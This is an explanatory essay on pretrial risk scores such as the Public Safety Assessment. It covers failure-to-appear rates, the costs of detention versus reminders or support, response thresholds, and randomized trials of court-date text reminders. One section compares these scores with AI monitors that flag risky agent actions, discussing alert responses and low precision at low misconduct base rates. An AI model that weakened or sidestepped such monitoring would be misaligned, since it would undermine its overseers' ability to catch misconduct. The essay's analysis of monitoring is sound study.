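# How the available responses determine the harm of a risk prediction

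## What risk scores and AI monitors predict, and what follows a prediction

A risk prediction is an estimate of how likely an unwanted event is. Many American courts use one to judge whether a defendant will miss a court date, and AI companies have begun to run similar checks on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The estimate has no effect until somebody acts on it, and the harm of a wrong prediction depends on the responses available to that person, which include doing nothing.

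Suppose police arrest a thirty-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one old misdemeanor conviction, and has never served a sentence. He missed two court dates in the past two years and one before that. A widely used risk tool gives him the worst possible score for missing court. If he would in fact have come this time without prompting, the harm of the error depends on how the court responds to the score. If it sends a text message two days before the hearing, he loses a few seconds reading something he already knew. If it jails him, he may be held for weeks and lose his job or his apartment.

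### From arrest to bench warrant

In most of the United States, a person under arrest first sees a judge within a day or two. *The US Pretrial System* (Dobbie and Yang, 2021) describes hearings that last from ten seconds to a few minutes, often over a video link from the jail. In Utah, the judge makes the first decision without a hearing, using a file that contains the charges, a sworn statement of a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and whatever criminal history the judge looks up (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*).

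The judge can release the defendant on only a promise to return, which lawyers call release on recognizance. The judge can also attach conditions, such as regular reporting to a pretrial officer, drug testing or an electronic monitor. The judge can require cash bail, which is money the defendant must post to get out and the court can keep if the defendant fails to return. Or the judge can refuse release. Dobbie and Yang report that in 2009, among people facing felony charges in the 75 largest counties, 38 percent posted bail and went home, 34 percent stayed in jail because they had not paid it, 24 percent went home without a financial condition, and 4 percent were not offered release. These figures are old, but the federal government has collected no national court data of this kind since then, according to *How many jail stays are due to missed court dates?* (Kang-Brown, 2026), a briefing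 for the Prison Policy Initiative, which campaigns against mass incarceration.

A case often has several court dates, and a defendant can miss any of them. In the same 2009 data, 17 percent of released defendants missed at least one date, but only 3 percent were still missing at the end of the year. So most people who miss a date come back, or the police bring them back. Wirkus, Makowske and Zarnow (2025) say in *Missing In Actions*, a report from the National Center for State Courts, that most absentees are not trying to evade justice. Some cannot get off work or pay for a ride, and others forget or never received the notice.

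Courts call a missed court date a failure to appear, whatever the reason for it. In a typical minor case, according to Wirkus and colleagues, the lawyers and the judge talk for about five minutes, the judge issues a bench warrant (an order to arrest the defendant) and suspends the defendant's driver's license, and the clerk sets a new hearing for a month later. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How to Get More People to Show Up for Court* (2023) points out that the warrant can stay open for years, so a traffic stop over a broken taillight can end in jail. Kang-Brown estimates from the public rosters of 562 jails that American jails book people about 546,000 times a year only for missing a court date. Kang-Brown considers that a lower bound because many rosters record such arrests under vaguer labels.

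A warrant for a missed court date also affects how harmful the court's options are at the start of the case. Releasing a forgetful defendant and doing nothing more can still lead to jail, though it looks like the mildest response. If the court has the defendant arrested for missing the date, the defendant ends up in jail a few weeks later and with a worse record.

### The Public Safety Assessment

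The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the tool that scored the man in the example. A philanthropic foundation, now part of Arnold Ventures, developed it in 2013, and dozens of jurisdictions give it to judges. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* reports that the developers gathered about 1.5 million cases and 960 candidate risk factors, then restricted the study to the 746,525 cases in which the defendant was released at some point before the case ended. This restriction was necessary because a person in jail has no opportunity to skip court.

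Nine factors survived. One is age at arrest. The other eight concern the charge and the person's criminal history:

- whether the current offense is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest
- any earlier misdemeanor conviction
- any earlier felony conviction
- any earlier violent conviction
- missed court dates in the past two years
- missed court dates before that
- any earlier sentence to incarceration

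The PSA converts these into separate scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. Lower scores mean lower predicted risk.

Anyone can calculate the scores from the point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the national initiative that supports the tool's users. For failure to appear, a pending charge and any prior conviction add one point each. One court date missed in the past two years adds two points, two or more add four, and an older missed date adds one. The man arrested for shoplifting gets all seven points, which convert to a score of 6. His score for a new arrest is 4, and he gets no violence flag. Five of his seven points for failure to appear come from missed court dates, so that score largely summarizes his past attendance.

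The PSA counts a failure to appear only when a person misses a hearing *and* the court responds with a warrant or something like it. A court that rescheduled the first missed hearing instead would record fewer failures even if no one behaved differently, so the outcome the score predicts depends partly on the court's response. A 6, the worst score, is a rank and carries no fixed probability, and most people who receive it come to court. In the places where researchers developed and validated the PSA, 65 percent of people with a 6 were likely to appear, and Tuolumne County (2024), in California, uses that figure until it has local data. Boone County Adult Court Services' *Boone County, Missouri Release Conditions Matrix (RCM)* gives a figure of 60 percent.

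Guidance on how a judge should respond to the scores comes from a separate document, a local grid that matches each pair of scores to a level of supervision or, in older versions, to a recommendation on release. Imai and colleagues explain that the scores are the same in every jurisdiction, while the grid reflects local circumstances and values. The same score can therefore have very different consequences. Under the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, the man's score of 6 leads to a detention hearing, with the heaviest supervision if the judge releases him. Under Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, it leads to release with court-date notices, phone check-ins and one office visit a month.

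Since 2018, the PSA's sponsors have recommended a grid that applies only after a judge has decided to release the defendant, and Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* tells jurisdictions to keep detention and cash bail out of any grid. These recommendations change the responses available under the grid without requiring any change to the tool's nine factors.

Judges also often depart from the grid. In the randomized trial that Imai and colleagues ran in Utah, judges who saw the PSA report set cash bail against a recommendation of plain release in 46 percent of all cases, compared with 53 percent for judges who didn't see it. In Fulton County, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, nearly 40 percent of the people who stayed in jail until their cases ended had scored a 1 or a 2 for failure to appear. What a risk score does to people therefore depends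 on the grid and the judges' habits as well as the score, and studying the score alone reveals little about either.

### AI monitors and their flags

An AI monitor is a system, often an AI model itself, that checks what an AI agent does and flags actions that look risky. It may check the commands the agent runs, the files it changes, or the reasoning it writes down. A flag signals that the session needs attention. Like a PSA score, it is an estimate and does not prove wrongdoing. The PSA concerns an event weeks away, whereas a flag usually concerns something the agent has just done or is about to do.

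The response is again a separate choice from the prediction. A developer who uses OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* can ask for alerts without turning on automatic stopping. A flag can also correctly identify behavior that warrants no action against anyone. IT Brief UK reported that many of the roughly 1,000 conversations that set off moderate alerts inside OpenAI came from staff who were deliberately provoking the models as a test.

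### Counting the errors

The same few terms describe mistakes in both settings, and a table of counts can illustrate them. Imagine 1,000 defendants released before trial, 170 of whom would miss a court date, in line with the 17 percent rate from 2009. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 have a score of 6, a share invented for this example, and the court flags those 100 and no one else. Of those flagged, 65 would appear in court, as in the PSA's validation data.

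| | Would miss a date | Would appear | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged (score of 6) | 35 | 65 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| All defendants | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The base rate is how common the event is in the whole group, here 17 percent. A false positive is a flagged person for whom the event would not have occurred, and here 65 of the 100 people flagged are false positives. Precision is the share of flagged people for whom the event would occur, here 35 percent. That is about twice the base rate, so the score is informative, but a court that jailed everyone flagged would jail nearly two people needlessly for each absence it prevented.

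A threshold is the level of risk above which a given response applies. In the validation data, 69 percent of people with a score of 5 were likely to appear in court. If a court lowers its threshold to include them, and this adds 100 defendants, the response reaches 31 more people who would have missed a date and 69 more who would not. Whether this is a good trade depends on the response as well as the counts. It is obviously good for a text message, and Tuolumne County has no threshold for reminders because it sends them to everyone it releases. The trade is much harder to justify for jail, so a court with several available responses needs more than one threshold.

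With AI agents, the main difficulty is likely to be the low base rate of misconduct. Suppose that 10 sessions in 100,000 involve misconduct, and that a monitor catches 9 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. These hypothetical numbers are optimistic about the monitor's accuracy. It would raise about 1,009 flags, of which 9 would be correct. Its precision would be below 1 percent, even though it would classify about 99 percent of all sessions correctly.

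The choice of response also affects whether anyone discovers the mistake. If the man in the example gets a text and comes to court, the court has a record of his attendance, though the text may be why he came. If he gets the harshest response, jail, he cannot miss a date, so nobody can learn from the record that he would have come and the prediction was a false positive.

### Prediction or diagnosis

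All of these quantities measure how well somebody predicts. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Interventions over Predictions* that the debate over risk assessment has focused on accuracy and bias when it should be about purpose. In their view, a tool that only forecasts treats risk as a fixed property of the person. It can suggest that a court should not release someone, but it offers little guidance on what would improve the outcome. They want risk assessment to diagnose what drives the unwanted event and then test which interventions reduce it, ideally in randomized experiments. They apply this to pretrial decisions too, which others regard as pure forecasting.

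Barabas and colleagues' technical argument is that the usual statistical methods find whatever correlates with an outcome, but changing a correlate may not change the outcome. In an example they borrow from Prins and Reich, heavy policing of a neighborhood causes both more re-arrests and more resentment of the police. Resentment then predicts re-arrest, but a program to reduce resentment would not reduce re-arrests. Barabas and colleagues add that machine learning has the same problem, because it extends the search for correlates to more variables. They would use machine learning to suggest possible causes, which experiments could then confirm or rule out.

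The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) predicts missed court dates from pending charges, prior convictions and past failures to appear. The court can't change any of these, and none of them shows whether a defendant forgot, had no ride or was afraid to come, so the court can't use the score to choose which kind of help to offer. The score is more useful where help is scarce. A county with twenty places in a transport program must still decide who gets them, and it will probably rely partly on some estimate of who is likely to miss court.

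Dobbie and Yang are more hopeful about prediction, and suggest that judges who made greater use of algorithms could reduce detention, pretrial crime and racial disparities at the same time. Scholars who share this view see the release decision as a forecast that judges make badly, so they expect that a more accurate tool alone would lead courts to jail fewer of the wrong people. A better forecast would shrink the 65 in the table, but the court still would not know whether the other 35 need a reminder or a ride.

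## Work out what each response costs when the prediction is wrong

To choose between a reminder, a ride and a jail cell, a court needs to know what each one costs and how much it helps, as well as how likely the defendant is to miss court. A short formula combines these quantities. Let p be the probability that the defendant misses court if nobody intervenes, and L the loss if that happens. Each response has a cost c, which somebody bears whether or not the prediction was right, and it removes a fraction e of the risk. The expected total cost of a response is

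c + p(1 − e)L

and the rule is to choose the response for which this sum is smallest. For doing nothing, c and e are both zero, so it costs pL.

The formula treats the two kinds of error separately. If the defendant would have come anyway, the response achieves nothing, and the harm of the false positive is the response's full cost, c. If the defendant would have missed court and the court did nothing, the harm is L. A better risk score improves the estimate of p but does not change the other three numbers. Both c and L have to include harm to everyone affected, so c for a jail stay includes the defendant's lost wages and liberty as well as what the county pays for the bed.

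### Thresholds between responses

A response is better than doing nothing when its cost is smaller than the loss it can be expected to prevent, which is peL. It therefore pays when p is above c/(eL). The same reasoning works for any two responses. Suppose a mild one costs c₁ and removes a fraction e₁ of the risk, while a severe one costs c₂ and removes e₂. The severe one is better when its extra cost is smaller than the extra loss it prevents, which happens when

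p > (c₂ − c₁) / ((e₂ − e₁)L)

The risk that justifies a severe response depends on what else the court could do. Adding a mild response raises the threshold for the severe one whenever the mild one costs less per unit of risk removed (c₁/e₁ < c₂/e₂).

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Let a missed court date cost 10,000. A reminder costs 1 and cuts the risk by 20 percent. Support, such as a ride or childcare, costs 200 and cuts it by 50 percent. Detention costs 4,000 and cuts it by 100 percent. (Real effects of reminders and real harms of detention come later; these figures only serve the arithmetic.)

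If the court can only detain people or do nothing, detention is the better choice above a risk of 4,000/10,000, or 40 percent. If the court can also send reminders, detention has to be better than a reminder, so the threshold rises to 3,999/8,000, or about 50 percent. If it can offer support as well, the threshold rises to 3,800/5,000, or 76 percent. For a defendant with a 60 percent risk, the best response changes from detention under the first set of options to support under the third, even though the defendant and the prediction are the same.

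The expected costs at four levels of risk, with the invented prices, are as follows.

| Risk of missing court | Nothing | Reminder | Support | Detention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 500 | 401 | 450 | 4,000 |
| 45% | 4,500 | 3,601 | 2,450 | 4,000 |
| 60% | 6,000 | 4,801 | 3,200 | 4,000 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 6,401 | 4,200 | 4,000 |

If the risk is 45 percent and a judge can only choose between jail and doing nothing, jail is the right choice, but it costs 1,550 more than support would have. A reminder is better than doing nothing at any risk above 0.05 percent, and support becomes better than a reminder at about 6.6 percent.

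Real scores rarely come near the upper thresholds. The worst PSA score for failure to appear corresponds to a risk of about 35 percent, which is too low to justify detention under these values, even if the only alternative is to do nothing. Boone County's figure implies a risk of 40 percent, which is exactly at the threshold for choosing detention over doing nothing.

### What the false positives cost

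Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss court. The court flags 300 people and is right about 120 of them, so 180 are false positives. If the court detains all 300, the false positives cost 720,000. If it offers the same 300 people support instead, the false positives cost 36,000, and if it sends them reminders, the false positives cost 180.

Detaining all 300 people costs 1.2 million and prevents 120 absences, which would also have cost 1.2 million. The court breaks even because the precision of its flags, 40 percent, equals the threshold for detention over doing nothing. On average, any proposed response is worth using on a flagged group only if the precision of the flag exceeds its threshold.

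The flag is hardly needed for reminders. Sending them only to the 300 flagged defendants prevents 24 absences, while sending them to everyone prevents 40, because 80 of the 200 people who would miss court are unflagged. The 700 additional messages cost 700 in total and prevent 16 more absences, worth 160,000.

At these prices, the same is true of support. The unflagged defendants have an average risk of 80 in 700, or 11 percent, and support is worth its cost above 6.6 percent. A court with enough places should therefore offer support to all 1,000 people. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) defines the value of a prediction as the expected loss that a decision-maker avoids by acting on it, compared with acting as if the outcome were unrelated to the available information. By this definition, the flag is worth nothing to a court with enough places, because the court would offer everyone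 support without it.

The flag becomes valuable when there aren't enough support places for everyone. Suppose the court has 300 places and sends reminders to everybody else. Filling the places by lottery prevents 58 absences, while giving them to the flagged defendants prevents 76. Using the flag therefore prevents 18 more absences, which is worth 180,000.

*One if by Land* also notes that a prediction never has negative value for someone who knows the true probabilities and always picks the best action. A court that jails people simply because they have the top score does not meet this condition, and a prediction can leave it worse off than having none.

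### Better ranking with the same responses

Many courts can't add responses quickly, and a more accurate score may be the only improvement available to them. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence that it would help. The paper trained a machine-learning model on bail cases from New York City and simulated what would happen if judges released people in order of predicted risk. In one simulation, failure to appear, the risk that New York law told judges to consider, fell by up to 24.7 percent with no change in the share of defendants in jail. In another, the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9 percent with no increase in failure to appear. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for failure to appear in these figures.

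The only responses in this simulation are jail and release. All of the model's gain comes from jailing some high-risk defendants whom judges released and releasing low-risk defendants whom judges jailed.

Kleinberg and colleagues used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some much more lenient than others, to get around the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. They could start with the people lenient judges had released, whose outcomes are on record, and let the model choose which of them to jail until the jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. This method handles the missing data well, but it doesn't show whether judges would follow the model's advice, and the judges in the Utah trial often departed from the grid.

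The size of the benefit also depends on the responses available. Suppose the invented court gets a better tool that still flags 300 people but is right about 150 of them instead of 120. The table gives the court's net saving compared with doing nothing for anyone.

| Responses available | 120 correct flags | 150 correct flags |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detention or nothing | 0 | 300,000 |
| 300 support places, reminders for the rest | 699,300 | 789,300 |
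| Support for everyone | 800,000 | 800,000 |

The better prediction tool is worth 300,000 to a court that can only detain or do nothing, 90,000 to one with limited support, and nothing to one that can support everyone. Adding reminders and 300 support places while keeping the old tool saves more than twice as much as improving the tool and keeping the old responses. This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that support halves the risk, and a county whose support program barely works would get a different answer. The arguments for better prediction and for more responses are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a court can gain a lot from ranking people better when jail is its only response, which is also when adding a cheaper response is likely to help most.

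### When prediction is worth buying

A small literature compares money spent on prediction with money spent on the help itself. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, considers a planner with places for a share α of the population and a predictor that explains a fraction γ² of the variation in how much people would benefit. If benefits follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the planner's total benefit per head is

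αμ + γσφ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α))

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹(1 − α) is the cutoff that leaves a share α above it. The first term is what a lottery would achieve. The second is the gain from choosing people well.

Perdomo then divides the gain from a small increase in places by the gain from a small improvement in the predictor, and calls the result the prediction-access ratio. When places are scarce and average benefits are small relative to their spread, the ratio is roughly γ/α. For a program with places for 1 percent of people and a predictor that explains 4 percent of the variation, α is 0.01 and γ is 0.2, so the ratio is about 20. Adding places is then a better use of money unless it costs about 20 times as much as an equal increase in γ, because a more accurate predictor only improves the choice of the few people who get a place, while a new place helps someone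 who would have had none.

Perdomo's result assumes that most people benefit from the intervention, so giving a place to the wrong person wastes it but does not injure them. Perdomo says explicitly that the analysis does not carry over to harmful interventions, where predictions are also needed to rule people out. The argument therefore supports wider access to reminders and rides, but not wider use of jail.

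Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, explicitly make the same assumption, that a false positive does no harm. They measure success by the share of the neediest people that a program finds. In their model, better prediction helps most when the existing tool explains almost none of the variation or almost all of it. When it explains 15 to 85 percent, and the program has no more places than people in need, a small increase in places lets the program find more of those people than an equal increase in the variation explained. They found similar results in records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers.

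Neither result settles what a particular agency should do, because agencies have different costs and goals. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, compute the trade-off from an agency's own data. One of their cases is a hypothetical cash program in Ethiopia, simulated with survey data on 4,694 households. Surveying a household to estimate its poverty costs $13, and a transfer costs $100. If the goal is to reach as many poor households as possible, a program that has surveyed 20 percent of households and pays 5 percent has about the right balance and should expand both together. If the goal gives more weight to the very poorest, the same program should shift money from transfers to surveys.

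A court faces a similar choice when it sets L. It can count every missed date equally, or count a missed trial, with witnesses waiting, as far worse than a missed five-minute status hearing. Counting the trial as worse makes it more valuable to know who will miss which hearing, and could justify paying for a better tool when equal counting would not.

More data can also add little. In the German case study by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, most of the gain from prediction came from data on a jobseeker's past dealings with the employment agency, and other records contributed little. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali et al., 2025) shows with a mathematical model that a planner who waits to collect more observations can end up with a worse ranking and less ability to help, even as the individual predictions become more accurate.

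A planner can also direct help by cruder means than individual scores. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares paying for predictions about individuals with picking the worst-off schools or neighborhoods and letting local staff distribute the help. The paper finds that individual prediction does better only when the schools or neighborhoods are fairly equal and the budget is large. In an illustration with eight school districts around Los Angeles, where prediction uses 20 percent of the budget, picking districts does better. Picking districts also does better in New York State, where the districts are more unequal, but does worse in Utah, where they are more alike.

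Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, reach a different conclusion about outreach workers who go door to door to prevent evictions. They point out that Shirali and colleagues include the cost of prediction in the individual method but assume that local staff already know which people are doing well and can be skipped. Canvassers don't know this, so they have to knock on every door. For St. Louis County, Mashiat and colleagues assume that a visit cuts the risk of eviction by 30 percent and that the budget would cover every property in three neighborhoods. They estimate that visits to high-risk properties would avert 67 evictions, compared with 12 for visits to whole neighborhoods.

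The disagreement is largely about c. Individual prediction is valuable when each mistaken contact uses a canvasser's time and nobody on the spot can correct the list. Much the same is true when a caseworker phones defendants before their hearings. An automated text message costs so little that neither method of targeting is worth using.

### Who bears the costs, and the price of a day in jail

The rule adds up harms that fall on different people. When a court jails someone who would have come to court, the defendant and the defendant's family bear most of c. When it releases someone who then stays away, L falls on the court, the witnesses and perhaps a victim. The deciding official bears little of either, though a release that goes wrong may be embarrassing and an unnecessary detention usually isn't.

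This makes it easy to undercount the harm to one side. If the whole 4,000 in the invented example is harm to the defendant and the court counts it at half its value, the threshold for detention over support drops from 76 percent to 36 percent, which is about the risk level of defendants with the worst PSA score. How the court values that harm matters more here than any plausible improvement in the score.

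Stevenson and Mayson, in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, read constitutional law as allowing preventive detention only if it prevents more harm than it causes. They argue that the ban on punishment before trial forbids courts from discounting the harm to detainees, but suspect that American courts discount it anyway. Lost liberty and crime are hard to measure on one scale. Money is a poor scale because how much a dollar matters to a person depends on how much money they have, as The Appeal's *Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail* explains.

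Stevenson and Mayson asked survey respondents to imagine being both the detainee and the crime victim, and to say how much jail time would be as bad as a given crime. The median respondent considered one day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, gender and class, and among people who had been in jail or been crime victims. Even people in the highest-risk group of one widely used risk tool have only a 2.5 percent chance of being arrested for a new violent offense within a month, so a court would have to hold forty of them for a month to avert one violent offense. Imagined harms may differ from real ones, and the survey leaves out costs to the public, which Stevenson and Mayson expect from both detention and crime. Still, jail would have to be many times less unpleasant than respondents think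 for this detention to prevent more harm than it causes.

Stevenson and Mayson leave aside the risk of missing court, but a court can put their figures for the harm of jail into the rule to find how bad a missed date would have to be to justify detention. Suppose a defendant has a 35 percent risk of missing court and the only alternative to jail is to do nothing. A month in jail is justified only if L, the harm of a missed date, is at least c/0.35, or nearly three aggravated assaults. Even a single day is justified only if a missed date is at least as bad as nearly three burglaries. A missed hearing in a shoplifting case seems unlikely to be that harmful, since most people who miss a date come back.

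Stevenson and Mayson acknowledge a widely held view that the state may never lock up a responsible adult only to prevent a future crime, even if the calculation favors it. No finite weight against detention can represent this view in the rule, because a large enough L would outweigh it. A court that holds this view, or that has laws to the same effect, should exclude detention before it calculates anything, then use the rule to choose among the remaining responses.

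The loss L isn't fixed either, because part of it comes from the warrant and arrest that follow an absence. If the invented court set a new date after a first absence instead of issuing a warrant, and this halved L to 5,000, the formula would put the threshold for choosing detention over support at 152 percent, which no defendant could reach.

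## Send court-date reminders

At the invented prices, a reminder was worth sending to almost every defendant, assuming that reminders cut the risk of a missed court date by 20 percent. In the three randomized trials with the clearest results, text messages cut missed dates, or the warrants that follow them, by 20 to 39 percent and cost less than a dollar per defendant. Other trials found smaller effects or none.

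### A new form and text messages in New York City

In 2015, about 40 percent of people in New York City who received a summons for a low-level offense, such as trespassing in a park, missed their court date. Police usually give people a form for these offenses instead of arresting them, with a date to appear in court 60 to 90 days later. At the time, the city sent no other notice. The form mostly described the person and the offense, with the court date at the bottom and the warning about an arrest warrant on the back.

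For *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court*, Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020) worked with the city on a new form that put the date and place at the top and the warning on the front in bold. The forms were not randomly assigned. Officers switched when their old pad ran out or a supervisor handed out new ones, so the researchers compared the last people to get an old form from each officer with the first to get a new one from the same officer. The two groups had similar records and offenses. With the new form, the share who missed court fell from 47 percent to 40.8 percent, a relative reduction of 13 percent. The new form costs no more than the old one.

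The second study was a randomized trial among 23,243 people who had received the new form and given the officer a cellphone number. One group got no texts. The others got texts seven days, three days and one day before court, in one of three wordings.

| Messages | Missed court | Relative reduction |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 37.9% | |
| Prompts to plan the trip | 31.9% | 16% |
| Consequences of missing court | 29.0% | 23% |
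| Both | 28.0% | 26% |

Together, the three wordings cut the rate to 29.9 percent, a relative reduction of 21 percent. All of them gave the date and place, so the trial doesn't show how well a bare reminder works. The "consequences" texts also mentioned that the court might dismiss the ticket and that a public defender would be there to help, so their advantage over the planning texts may come partly from reassurance.

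The texts reduced absences by 8 percentage points among the people who got them, compared with about 6 points for the form. But only about 11 percent of defendants had given a phone number, so the texts reduced absences across the whole group by less than 1 point. The form prevented far more absences because everyone received it.

### Mistakes and deliberate absences

Warrants and fines are meant to deter people from deciding to skip court, so they can't do much about people who forget. Fishbane and colleagues ran five online experiments on this problem. In one, 725 New Yorkers imagined getting a summons, looked at the old or new summons form, and then did a word puzzle. Afterwards, 19 percent of those who saw the old form could pick out their court date, compared with 38 percent of those who saw the new one. With the old form, 41 percent knew that the penalty for missing court was a warrant,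 compared with 52 percent with the new one.

In another experiment, 65 percent of members of the public, on average, preferred reminders or clearer paperwork to stiffer penalties for missed doctor's appointments, unpaid bills and similar lapses, but only 43 percent did for missed court dates. In a separate experiment, support for reminders and clearer forms was 63 percent, compared with 82 percent among people who first wrote down one reason why somebody might miss court by accident. Writing down a reason for skipping court on purpose made no difference, which suggests that people already assumed absences were deliberate. Among 145 criminal justice professionals, most of them prosecutors, 89 percent preferred reminders or clearer forms, though this group, recruited through mailing lists, may have been unusually keen on reform.

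The field trial is better evidence of why people miss court than these experiments, which measure beliefs about absentees. A warning about arrest might have changed the minds of some people who planned to stay away, but the planning texts didn't mention penalties and still prevented about one absence in six. At least that share of absences seems to come from forgetting, confusion or poor planning.

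### Warrants and jail in Santa Clara County

The New York trial covered minor offenses and did not measure whether reminders kept anyone out of jail. *Automated reminders reduce incarceration for missed court dates* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 5,709 clients of the public defender in Santa Clara County, California, whose charges ranged from probation-type violations to felonies. Half of them, chosen at random, got texts seven days, three days and one day before each hearing. The texts gave the time and courtroom and asked for a reply of "yes". Clients who hadn't replied by the last day got a text that mentioned a possible warrant and gave their lawyer's phone number.

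| Outcome | No texts | Texts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warrant at the first court date | 12.1% | 9.7% |
| At least one warrant during the trial | 20.7% | 17.6% |
| Jailed on such a warrant | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The result for jail is the least certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.6 points for the reduction. It is also the most relevant to the harm of a missed date. The researchers counted only people whom a judge jailed at a warrant hearing with no new charges, so the missed date alone explains the jailing.

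The texts cost about 60 cents per defendant per case. The county spends roughly $19 for each client it spares a warrant and $43 for each client it spares jail. The texts helped even though these clients had lawyers who could have reminded them.

### What happens after a missed date

*Tripping through Hoops* (Emanuel and Ho, 2022) reports the largest trial, which analyzed 30,870 defendants in an unnamed county court system. Most had traffic cases, and the rest had municipal or misdemeanor cases. Half got no reminder. A quarter got texts 14 days, 7 days and 1 day before their hearing. The texts gave the hearing details, the penalty for absence and the options the court offered, such as a new date or a payment plan. The last quarter got the same texts and could also text questions to court staff, who could reschedule their hearing.

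Both kinds of reminder cut failures to appear by about 39 percent, from a starting rate of 21 percent. Access to staff raised the cost from 10 cents to 78 cents per defendant without reducing failures further, but it did help more people change their dates. Among defendants who got no texts, 3.7 percent rescheduled. Reminders raised that rate by 4.1 points with staff help and by 1.8 points without it. The cheaper version is enough for a court that cares only about missed dates, but one that wants to help defendants fit hearings around work may find the extra 68 cents worthwhile.

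Emanuel and Ho also used the trial to estimate the later effects of missing a court date. People who miss court differ in other ways from people who attend, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Random assignment solves this problem if the texts affect later outcomes only by preventing absences. In minor traffic cases, where the court convicts absent defendants automatically, the texts reduced the average payment in fines and fees by about $7 and prevented 8.8 failures to appear per 100 defendants. Dividing $7 by 0.088 gives the effect of a missed date, which raised the payment by about $80, or 60 percent. Because most people paid late, Emanuel and Ho compare this increase to interest of at least 196 percent a year on a loan.

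In more serious cases, a missed date led to a warrant but caused no detectable increase in jail bookings or new cases. Police in this county don't search for people with such warrants, and defendants can clear one by paying $100 online or filling out paperwork at the jail. In Santa Clara County, half of the public defender's clients who got a warrant between 2019 and 2021 were in jail on it within two years. The part of L that comes from the warrant can therefore differ greatly between counties. The measures also differ, since Emanuel and Ho counted bookings for any reason, which makes a small effect of the warrant harder to detect.

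The method has two further limits. First, the texts also told people about payment plans and other options, which could have changed what they paid even when the texts didn't prevent an absence. Second, the estimates apply only to people whose behavior the texts changed. In the warrant cases, about 22 percent of these people had missed court before, compared with 45 percent of everyone who missed court without a reminder. A missed date may do more harm to someone with a longer record.

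### Why some trials found less

Three other text-message trials found weaker results. *Sorry, Wrong Number* (Chivers and Barnes, 2018) tested a single text, sent the day before court, with 946 defendants in Hampshire and the Isle of Wight, England. Lowenkamp, Holsinger and Dierks (2018) tested reminders with 10,228 American defendants. *Can Text Messages Reduce Incarceration in Rural and Vulnerable Populations?* (Owens and Sloan, 2022) tested one text, sent three days before court, in rural Shasta County, California.

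The table compares the six trials. The figures for the first two of these three come from Chohlas-Wood and colleagues. The outcome is a missed court date, except in Santa Clara County and Hampshire, where it is a warrant.

| Trial | Defendants | No texts | Texts | Relative change | Statistically significant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| New York City | 23,243 | 37.9% | 29.9% | −21% | Yes |
| Santa Clara County | 5,709 | 12.1% | 9.7% | −20% | Yes |
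| Emanuel and Ho's county | 30,870 | 21% | 13% | −39% | Yes |
| Lowenkamp and colleagues | 10,228 | 13% | 11% | −18% | No |
| Shasta County, housed defendants | 1,096 | 50% | 45% | −10% | No |
| Hampshire | 946 | 22.5% | 24.3% | +8% | No |

J-PAL's *Using simple reminders to reduce failures to appear in court* (2023), a review from a research network that promotes randomized trials, counts nine of twelve trials of texts, calls and postcards as successes. It classes the last three in the table as finding no effect. This is too harsh for two of them, whose estimates point to fewer absences. If the reminders had no effect, chance would produce differences that large only about 7 or 8 times in 100. In an earlier manuscript, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that some of the trials were too small.

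The Hampshire result is harder to dismiss. It is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 3.5 percentage points to an increase of about 7, and even that reduction falls short of the 20 percent reduction in Santa Clara County. A single text the day before may come too late for someone who needs to arrange time off work. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates programs, notes that the effect did not vary significantly with age, distance from the courthouse or past absences.

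The main problem in Shasta County was that about 47 percent of the phone numbers in the court's database were wrong or incomplete. The trial still counted everyone assigned to get a text, whether or not it arrived. If a text that never arrives has no effect, a 5-point reduction across the whole group means a reduction of over 9 points among the 53 percent the court could reach. That reduction is about 19 percent of the starting rate, close to the results in New York and Santa Clara County.

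The same trial included 363 people whom the court considered likely to be homeless, mostly based on charges such as unlawful camping. Owens and Sloan found no effect on this group, and bad phone numbers did not explain the difference. But the group was small, and according to the published abstract in the AEA RCT Registry, the trial could not rule out large effects in either direction. The result gives courts no good reason to stop texting homeless defendants or to expect the texts to be enough.

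The 39 percent reduction at the other end of the table partly reflects what counted as a failure to appear. In Emanuel and Ho's county, defendants complied if they came to court, rescheduled the hearing beforehand, or, in some cases, pleaded guilty and paid. In the minor traffic cases, failures fell by 8.8 points, but in-person attendance rose by only 1.9 points. Most of the rest came from people who paid early or changed the date. A court that requires everyone to come in person should expect a smaller effect.

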